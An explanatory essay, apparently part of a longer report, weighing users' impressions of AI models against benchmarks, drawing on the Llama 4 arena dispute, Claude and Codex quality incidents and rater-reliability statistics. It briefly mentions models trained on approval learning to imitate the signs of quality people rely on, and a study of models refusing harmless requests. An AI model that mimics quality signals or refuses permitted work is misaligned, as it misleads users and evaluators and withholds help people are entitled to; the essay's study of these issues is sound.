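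Another explanation is that AI makes work feel easier, and people mistake ease for speed. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 24 short tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or summarising a story. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, with or without GPT-4o. The first group expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. GPT-4o saved no time overall, but the people who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale.

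This shows that effort can fall while time stays the same, which the explanation requires. It doesn't show that the lower effort caused the misjudgement, because the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks. To test that, researchers would have to make the same work feel easier or harder and then ask people how long it took.

Some of METR's developers said that working with AI felt like less effort, while others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, perhaps partly because they found it less tiring. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, found 86% satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, although around 60% reported saving less than an hour. More than 100 engineers were neutral or dissatisfied despite reporting that they saved over two hours a week. Satisfaction evidently depends on more than the time people think they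 have saved, so it is a poor substitute for measuring time.

People may also misjudge how much a model helps because they never see how the same task would have gone without it. A developer, for example, fixes a given bug only once. This doesn't seem to be the problem on short tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,691 participants in which people predicted their unaided time well, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but predicted 43 seconds with AI when the actual time was 86. They seem to have overlooked how long it takes to write a prompt and read the reply. Nobody has separated errors about unaided time from errors about time with AI for work that takes hours, where unaided time is much harder to guess.

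The same experiments are the most direct test of whether experience helps. The researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it usually was on easy tasks like these. Two tasks provide very little experience, and some people may have just continued the way they started. But in the smaller study, people who often used AI in daily life made errors as large as everyone else's.

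Salience is an obvious possible explanation. An afternoon when an agent builds a whole feature is easier to remember than ten minutes spent correcting its code, even when those corrections happen several times a day. None of these studies tested this explanation. METR's developers gave their overall estimate only once, at the end. If they had also estimated the time saved after each task, and those estimates were accurate on average while the final one was too high, salience would be a likely cause. If the separate estimates were just as wrong, memory could not be the main problem.

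The change in people's tasks can explain why the survey's figures were higher for speed than for value. It can't explain the error in the 2025 trial, because the developers had chosen their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Some participants in the later experiment said that agents had changed what they worked on, but METR has not measured how much this affects people's estimates.

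### Comparing one model with another

Benchmarks usually compare models with each other. If people overestimated the help they got from every model by the same proportion, their ranking of the models would still be correct. METR's trial can't show whether the proportion is the same across models, because it compared working with AI to working without it.

The explanations above give some reason to expect that people misjudge some models more than others. If people mistake ease for speed, they will overrate a pleasant model more than an awkward one. If expectations affect their judgment, they will overrate a heavily advertised model more than an obscure one, since people who vibe-test a model normally know its name. However, the placebo studies compared "AI" with no AI and did not test whether the names of particular models have this effect.

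*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' benchmark scores with how fast programmers worked when using them and what the programmers thought of them. In the study, 243 people, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. Each person worked either without AI or with a single model, through a chat window or code autocomplete. The table lists the models from lowest to highest score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems.

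| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | 6.9 |

CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task, while a smaller model from the same family saved them no time. Yet people rated the larger model as less helpful and accepted only 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller one. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow, at about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models took. Despite these faults, people worked faster with it, and when they accepted one of its suggestions, they were more likely to keep the code than with the smaller model.

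HumanEval scores predicted some of the differences in how fast people worked. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, and people using it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o brought no detectable further gain in speed. So the benchmark separated a useless assistant from a useful one, but large gains in score beyond that point made little difference to users.

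People also rated chat assistants much more helpful than autocomplete, although they worked at about the same speed with either.

Each condition in this comparison had only about 25 to 40 people, and only GPT-3.5's saving in the table was statistically significant. Nobody tried two models, so the ratings for different models come from different people, who may have used the scale differently. The models are also very old, and half an hour with one is closer to a vibe-test than to long experience. The results show that people's ratings and their speed can rank models differently, but not how often this happens among people who have used current models for months.

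An experiment on whether programmers can tell which of two models helps them more would be easier to run than METR's. A company could hide the models' names, assign each task at random to one of the two, record how long the work took and how good it was, and ask its programmers every few weeks which model had helped them more. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part or hold back their hardest tasks.

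## Who was right when users and tests disagreed

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from past disputes in which the facts later came out. In some, users had noticed a fault that tests missed. In others, users had misread a change, or a bad test had misled them.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, in April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, gave an arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", enough for second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find the model better than others ranked below it.

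They were using a different model. In a statement that Willison reposted, the arena's operators said Meta had customised the version on the arena to win people's preference and should have made this clearer. The operators added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, The Decoder (2025) reported. Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The arena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview covered by The Decoder that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

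The users were right that the model they had downloaded did not deserve second place. This does not show that impressions are more reliable than tests, because an arena ranking also consists of impressions. The voters did prefer the customised version's answers, and the error was to credit the released model with that version's score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* also supports the users, ranking the released model 15th of 101 at the time of its release on an index of benchmark results. The fall to 32nd in the arena probably exaggerates how bad the model was, because many of the gaps between neighbouring models were marginal, according to The Decoder.

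### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had also tested many versions privately. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 arena contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google. Companies could publish the score of the version they liked best and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

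Publishing only the best score makes a model look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Let F(x) be the probability that one version scores below x. The probability that all N versions score below x is then F(x)^N, and the best score exceeds a typical one by an average of

E[best] − E[one] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx.

This integral is always positive if the scores vary at all, because raising a probability between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. Suppose the 27 versions were equally good, and the arena measured each with a standard error of 10 points and normally distributed errors. The integral is then about 2.0 standard errors, so the winner would look about 20 points better than it is. The gain would be about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with 50. For comparison, 24 points separated first place from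 seventh in the arena ranking of November 2026.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new entry. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each give or take about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these two scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from such chance differences.

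LMArena had a better point about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report that the gain in their simulation was about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the size depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. The gain also shrinks as new votes come in. If a version's score is 20 points too high by luck and it then receives as many new votes as it had before, the excess falls to about 10 points. With nine times as many new votes, it falls to about 2.

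LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is partly true. If the true scores of the 27 versions had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer would appear about 28 points better than average, and about half of that gap would be real. But "better" here means only that arena voters prefer it. Singh and colleagues found that adding arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the arena itself.

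A 20-point difference due to luck could move a model several places but is unlikely to explain a fall from second to 32nd. The customisation was probably the main cause, although Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, it marks the score of an unreleased model as preliminary, and the company must publicly commit to making the model available within two weeks of the score's release.

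### Faults that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. The complaints first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

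One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August, according to the status notice that Willison (2025) quoted, so whatever checks the company was running failed to expose it for weeks. Users as a group were right to complain. But according to the notice, the bug affected only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, so some who complained may never have received a faulty answer.

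Something similar happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers told Fortune (2026) that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. On 23 April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes of its own:

| In effect (2026) | Change | What the company's checks had shown |
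|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's idleness, a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | Nothing: the code passed human and automated review |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | No decline at first, then a 3% drop on a broader set of tests |

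Anthropic's tests had detected the loss in quality from the lower effort setting, and the company judged that faster answers were worth it. Its users disagreed, and their opinion is the better guide to that trade-off because they were the ones who waited for answers and did the debugging.

Testing failed to catch the caching bug, which made Claude forget why it had taken earlier steps, but only in sessions that someone had left idle and then resumed. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder for Anthropic to reproduce, and according to InfoQ (2026), the company's staff were using different builds of the program from the public. Even a good benchmark would never trigger such a bug if its tasks were short and started from scratch.

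The 3% drop was small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 70% to 67%, a test needs about 3,800 tasks per version if the two samples are independent, and fewer if both versions run the same tasks. Nobody could reliably notice a difference of that size in four days of work, though performance on some kinds of task may have fallen far more than the average.

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. She argued that since February Claude had been reasoning less, stopping early more often and editing code before it had researched the problem. According to VentureBeat, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said that one change she cited only hid the model's reasoning from the screen, but he thought two changes to default settings,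 on 9 February and 3 March, had probably affected what users saw. Eight days after her post, Anthropic fixed the caching bug. According to InfoQ, the company's account doesn't confirm all of her claims but closely matches the symptoms she reported.

Many users also accused Anthropic of secretly weakening its models to save computing power. The company denied this throughout, and nobody has produced evidence for it. Some users told Fortune (2026) they felt "gaslit". Users' complaints about the quality of the work had been correct for weeks before the company confirmed them, but that is no reason to believe the accusation of deliberate weakening.

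### Complaints that did not hold up as stated

Outsiders could check one claim from the same wave of complaints. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. It called this proof that the model was "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4% (apparently a different measure from the headline accuracy). According to VentureBeat, Calcraft thought most of the larger drop came from a single fabricated answer, which could easily be chance.

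By the day of BridgeMind's post, Anthropic had already reversed the effort setting and fixed the caching bug, and it had not yet added the limit on message length. None of the three affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but the claim that the model itself had collapsed relied on comparing results from two different tests.

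An older dispute was about whether GPT-4 had got worse. By the summer of 2023 many people were convinced from their own use that it had, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. Then Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and many readers took the results as proof of decline.

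One task was to say whether a number is prime, and at first all 500 numbers tested were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in guessing had looked like a large drop in ability.

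Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with the newsletter's finding. The newsletter had excluded numbers with small factors, while the revised test included many that were even or ended in 5, which the March version could often identify as composite.

The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. When Chen and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking, the average reply to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to four. Their other results suggest that this habit explains most of the decline:

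| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, not asked | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Number puzzle, asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Number puzzle, not asked | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Programs that ran and passed tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs without surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

The large falls occurred where the June version ignored an instruction that the March version had followed. In programming, the June version wrote more correct code but surrounded it with formatting marks that stopped it from running. Users who said GPT-4 had changed were right, and for anyone who fed its output straight into other software, it had become worse. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra described how developers come to trust a certain behaviour, which then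 changes without warning. But users who concluded that GPT-4 had lost its ability to write code mistook a change in behaviour for a loss of skill. These results don't show that the changes caused the complaints, and Willison's explanation also remains untested.

In December 2023, when people were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy, Rob Lynch tested whether GPT-4 Turbo wrote less if its instructions gave the month as December. Its replies averaged 4,086 characters for December and 4,298 for May, with 477 replies for each month, according to figures reposted by Willison (2023). DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that the researcher Ian Arawjo objected that Lynch's statistical test did not suit the data, and found no significant difference using a different test. Even if the 5% difference was real, it was probably too small to explain why people thought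 the model had become lazy.

### When an investigation finds nothing large

In October 2025, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that user complaints are hard to disprove. Users had been reporting a decline for weeks, but neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics showed one. The team moved all employees to the public version, linked each report to the hardware involved, and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported no single large cause.

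The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex summarises long conversations when it runs out of room, and each summary reduced its accuracy. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained that tasks took longer. The delay before the model responded had generally become shorter, but in some of those sessions the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. People had also begun connecting Codex to more external tools, so part of the decline may have come from their more complicated set-ups.

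The investigation missed a real bug, though, which an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The bug shipped on 1 October and stayed in the program until January 2026. It removed settings that certain scientific and graphics software needs, so some calculations ran about 11 times slower and others slower still. OpenAI had tested every version of the program since before the bug appeared and found no drop, presumably because the tests ran on machines that did not need the missing settings. The bug affected only some users and can't explain complaints from September.

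### Why the cases do not give an accuracy rate

Marked for what each side got right, the cases look like this:

| Case | Users' impressions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Right about a change, wrong about lost coding ability | Detected the change, but the first prime test was misleading |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Right about the released model | Benchmark index agreed with users; arena score belonged to another version |
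| Claude, August–September 2025 | Right | Failed to expose the faults for weeks |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Partly right | Found small faults and missed one |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Right about quality; no evidence for the alleged motive | Missed one fault, found another late, and had measured the third |
| Opus 4.6 "nerfed", April 2026 | Unsupported | Misleading until someone compared the same tasks |

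Users were right fairly often in the documented disputes, but that doesn't show how often they are right overall, because confirmed faults are more likely to be documented. When a company confirms a fault, it often publishes an explanation, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, and journalists report it. Usually nobody investigates when a few hundred people complain about a model that has not changed.

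Published cases could make users seem right far more often than they are. Suppose users complain 100 times that a model has got worse, and they are right 20 times. Companies find and announce the cause of ten of the real declines, and publish investigations of four of the 80 false alarms. Users would then be right in ten of the 14 public cases, or 71%, although they were right in only 20% of all cases.

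The record also undercounts the tests' successes. When a test stops a bad update before release, there are no user complaints or public explanation to record. Anthropic and OpenAI test changes before they ship, but outsiders don't know how many faults those tests have caught, or how many declines both the tests and the users have missed.

### A study that could measure it

To measure how often users' complaints are right, researchers would have to record them before anyone knows the cause. A company could ask a fixed panel of regular users every week whether its tool had got better, got worse or stayed the same, and on which kinds of task. An outside group would date and store the answers, log every change to the product and run the same tests each week on the public version.

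Some of the changes should be deliberate. The company could give a random half of the panel a lower effort setting without telling them when, and tell others about an update that never took place. Participants would agree to such trials in advance. Anthropic's switch to medium effort in March 2026 would have been a good opportunity, since Anthropic wanted to make the change anyway. Instead it announced the change to users, so their reactions may partly reflect what they had read.

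Researchers could then work out how often users notice a real decline and how often they report one that did not happen. Both numbers matter. Suppose users notice 60% of real declines and raise a false alarm in 10% of ordinary weeks, and that a real decline occurs in 5% of weeks. A complaint would then be correct with probability

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24.

Even fairly observant users would be wrong roughly three times in four when they reported a decline, mainly because real declines are rare. Researchers could calculate the same figures for the tests over the same weeks and see whether users or tests give the better warning.

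Parts of this already exist. The Codex team can trace a report to a particular machine, and Anthropic has promised to introduce risky changes gradually, so some users would have each change while others did not. But the Codex team began its investigation only after complaints had become widespread. By then people had read one another's posts, so their reports were no longer independent.

### Noticing a change and ranking two models

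In most of these cases, users were comparing a tool with its own past behaviour. A programmer who gives Claude Code similar work every day knows roughly what to expect and can notice when it starts forgetting things. Judging which of two models is better is harder, because the programmer would need to have used both on comparable work and to set aside differences in tone, speed and familiarity.

A sudden wave of complaints is a good reason to retest a product as users receive it, with the same build, default settings and hardware. It is weak evidence that a benchmark ranked the underlying models wrongly. Claude's scores from before August 2025 could have been accurate, because the later faults were in the systems that delivered its answers.

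Llama 4 is the only case here in which later evidence supported users who objected to a ranking. When the arena tested the version they had been using, it ranked far lower. Users also objected to GPT-4o-mini's high arena ranking in 2024, but no hidden version or bug came to light that could settle who was right.

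## Whose impressions count and how reliable they are

Anyone who argues that a benchmark contradicts "users" assumes that users broadly agree with one another. If they don't, they have no single view for it to match, and a low correlation with their opinions is only weak evidence against the benchmark.

### Rankings by individual users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked at how closely the most active voters in Chatbot Arena agreed with everyone else. They took votes on 20 models from 2023 and kept the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models using each person's votes alone and compared each ranking with the pooled one.

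They did this with both the Bradley-Terry method, which fits all of a person's votes at once, and the Elo method, which adjusts two models' ratings after each vote.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation with the pooled ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Range across the 115 users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

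With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

But both columns come from the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the calculation, not anyone's taste. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley-Terry detects individual preferences that Elo smooths away, but it may mostly be detecting chance. Without an added constraint, Bradley-Terry gives an infinitely high rating to any model that won all its contests, which happens easily when a user saw the model only twice.

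Even the 0.43 would be higher if each person had voted more. The users asked 59 different questions on average, and each vote compares two of the 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a person's votes. A rating estimated from six votes has a standard error of at least 142 Elo points. Suppose that a voter shares the crowd's tastes exactly, and that the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. Only about a third of the variance in this voter's ratings would come from true differences between the models, because 100²/(100² + 142²) = 0.33, and the ratings' expected correlation with the true ranking would be √0.33, or 0.58. For someone with the minimum of 25 votes, it would be about 0.41.

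So an average of 0.43 is not far below what people with identical tastes would produce. The 100 points are an assumption. If the models were further apart, individual taste would have to explain more of the disagreement. For comparison, Chiang and colleagues needed about 17,000 votes to estimate ratings to within 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 52 Elo points, but they were ranking more models.

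Gârbacea and colleagues also trained a program to predict people's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Its error was 35% lower for Elo, and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry, than if it had assumed everyone held the average opinion. This is weak evidence of stable individual preferences, because they tested the program on only 18 users and chose its design by how well it did on the same 18.

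A simpler check would be to split each person's votes in half at random and rank the models from each half. If a person's two halves agreed with each other more than with another person's votes, the difference in taste would be real.

### Agreement between experts and the crowd

Experts might give more consistent opinions. When Chiang and colleagues introduced Chatbot Arena, they had Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, rejudge a sample of contests between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers.

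The crowd agreed with the experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues call high. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these contests whoever judged them, and two people who each usually pick GPT-4 Turbo will often agree by chance. The last column below estimates this chance agreement from the published win rates, ignoring ties.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
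|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

Judges who simply favoured the stronger model would be expected to produce most of the agreement. The two experts did clearly better than chance on the Llama contests but barely better on the GPT-3.5 ones. Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no single right answer, and the crowd's extra disagreements to factual errors the voters missed.

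These models are long obsolete, but experts don't agree noticeably more often about newer ones. GDPval's professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers matched earlier decisions 68% of the time. This is probably partly because current models are closer in quality than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 were. Experts miss fewer errors than crowds do, but they still miss many.

### Karpathy's test of GPT-4.5

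Experienced users can also disagree with the public about which model is better. In February 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, company co-founder Andrej Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 to five prompts on X and asked people to vote. He expected the improvement to be subtle. In a note that Willison quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, he recalled a hackathon where people had looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and found few clear examples.

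*GPT-4.5* (2025), an Investing.com article about the launch, gives the results:

| Prompt | Share preferring GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, and GPT-4 replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

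Voters preferred the older model on four of the five. This surprised Karpathy, who had preferred GPT-4.5 every time. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025), he attributed the gap to "high taste", meaning that he noticed nuances that casual voters missed. He also suggested that he and those who agreed with him might be imagining the difference, that his examples might be poor, or that the models might be too similar to tell apart with such a small sample.

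The taste explanation doesn't fit well with the judgments of other experienced users. Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, agreed with the voters on four of the five prompts, although he thought GPT-4.5 had excellent taste. He warned that "taste" can come to mean just whatever people with taste prefer. Some evidence supports the view that the examples were poor. Mowshowitz thought both answers were bad in the three cases where he disagreed with Karpathy, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* thought the most obvious thing about the pairs was how similar they were.

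The sample was also tiny, however many people voted, because there were only five prompts. If most voters would prefer GPT-4.5's answer on 60% of all prompts like these, GPT-4 would still win at least four out of five randomly chosen prompts about 9% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reported that its own testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on 57% to 63% of queries. That modest lead is compatible with losing most of a five-prompt test.

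A writing benchmark that ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-4 would have matched the impressions of Karpathy and OpenAI's testers but not the poll results. Anyone validating the benchmark against impressions would first have to decide whose to use, and could easily choose the group that gave the answer they wanted.

### How unreliability lowers a correlation

Even if people agree about whose opinion matters, random error in that opinion makes any benchmark look less valid than it is. In 1904 Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

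observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

Reliability here is the share of the variance in a set of scores that is not due to random error. Random error in two sets of scores spreads each set out without making them rise and fall together, so it weakens the correlation between them.

Suppose that a coding benchmark would correlate 0.9 with users' opinions if both could be free of random error. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.9 and the reliability of the users' ratings is 0.5, the correlation a researcher can expect to see is

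0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60.

If a single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, most of the gap between a correlation of 0.60 and a perfect one comes from the ratings, so the 0.60 alone doesn't show that the benchmark is mediocre. The average of k independent ratings, each with reliability R, has a reliability of kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). Using four raters would therefore raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected correlation from 0.60 to 0.76.

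The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a benchmark's judge model and its users share a bias, that bias already makes the benchmark look more valid than it is, and correcting for unreliability exaggerates its validity further.

### What counts as error

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for people's ratings of complex work. In *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlated 0.52 on average. Psychologists who check hiring tests against such ratings often use this figure to correct for the supervisors' unreliability. For example, if a test correlates 0.25 with one supervisor's ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.25/√0.52, or about 0.35.

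Murphy and DeShon (2000) objected to this practice in *Interrater Correlations Do Not Estimate the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*. Two supervisors may see an employee in different situations or care about different parts of the job, so some of their disagreement is not random error. A single supervisor's ratings are much more consistent with each other, with an average reliability of 0.86 by that measure. Using that figure would raise the 0.25 only to 0.27. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that an employer wants to know how well someone performs, not what one supervisor thinks, so anything peculiar to that supervisor should count as error.

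Both sides have a point, because the right reliability figure depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose 40% of the variance in users' ratings of AI models reflects opinions everyone shares, 30% stable personal preferences and 30% chance. Two users' ratings would then correlate at 0.40, but one user's ratings on two occasions would correlate at 0.70. The lower figure is right for judging which model is better for people in general, and the higher one for choosing a model for one programmer, whose personal preferences should also count.

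In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used the correction to test whether models describe themselves accurately. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. Their answers grouped into five traits. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same traits.

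| Trait | Observed correlation | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness (is original, has opinions) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

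Four of the five correlations remain low even after the correction for inconsistent raters. The result for guardedness is the most convincing, because the raters were most consistent about it and the models' descriptions of themselves still did not match their ratings.

The verbosity result shows the danger of correcting for noisy ratings. The correction raises a moderate correlation of 0.40 to a high one, but it magnifies the uncertainty by the same factor. The 95% interval around the original correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by √0.31 gives an interval from −0.32 to 1.26, and no correlation can exceed 1. Anyone who defends a benchmark this way should therefore also publish the uncorrected correlation and the reliability, and should decide how to estimate the reliability before seeing which choice helps the benchmark.

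### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

A reliable impression can still be wrong, since people can agree on a mistake. Psychologists have long disagreed about when to trust experienced people's intuitions. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that what the expert notices predicts what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

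Nurses who sense that a premature baby is developing an infection can meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics years ahead usually can't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a professional may have good intuitions about some parts of a job and bad ones about others.

How well users of AI meet these conditions depends on the task:

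| Judgement about a model | Are there regular patterns? | Does the user get prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can write a short program | Yes | Yes, by running the program |
| Whether its code is easy to maintain | Partly | Only after weeks or months |
| Whether its code is secure | Partly | Often none until an attack |
| Whether its facts are right in an unfamiliar field | Few that a layperson can see | Rarely, unless the user checks |
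| Whether its personal advice is good | Weak | Slow and hard to interpret |
| How much time it saves | They vary between tasks | No, because nobody does the same task twice |
| Whether its writing pleases the user | Yes | Immediate |

A programmer's sense that a model often breaks the build is quite trustworthy, but their estimate of how much time the model saved is much less so. METR, for example, found that experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

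Regular patterns are also less stable in AI than in fires or infections. A model trained on people's approval can learn to imitate the signs of quality that they rely on, as Wen and colleagues found. New models arrive every few months, and a warning sign that was reliable in one may not be reliable in the next.

Feedback can correct a misleading intuition. In the passage that Willison reposted, Thane Ruthenis adds that Deep Research's summaries no longer impress him now that he knows their faults. A user who never checks the summaries does not get this feedback.

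Karpathy is the best judge of what makes him laugh, but he needs feedback from other people to predict what they will find funny. The poll provided that feedback, and the results surprised him.

### Different needs or noise

The most natural explanation is that people disagree about models because they need different things from them. A novelist and a database engineer can rank two models in opposite orders without either being mistaken, and experiments on personalised vibe-testing make such reversals plausible. If so, averaging everyone's rankings discards useful information.

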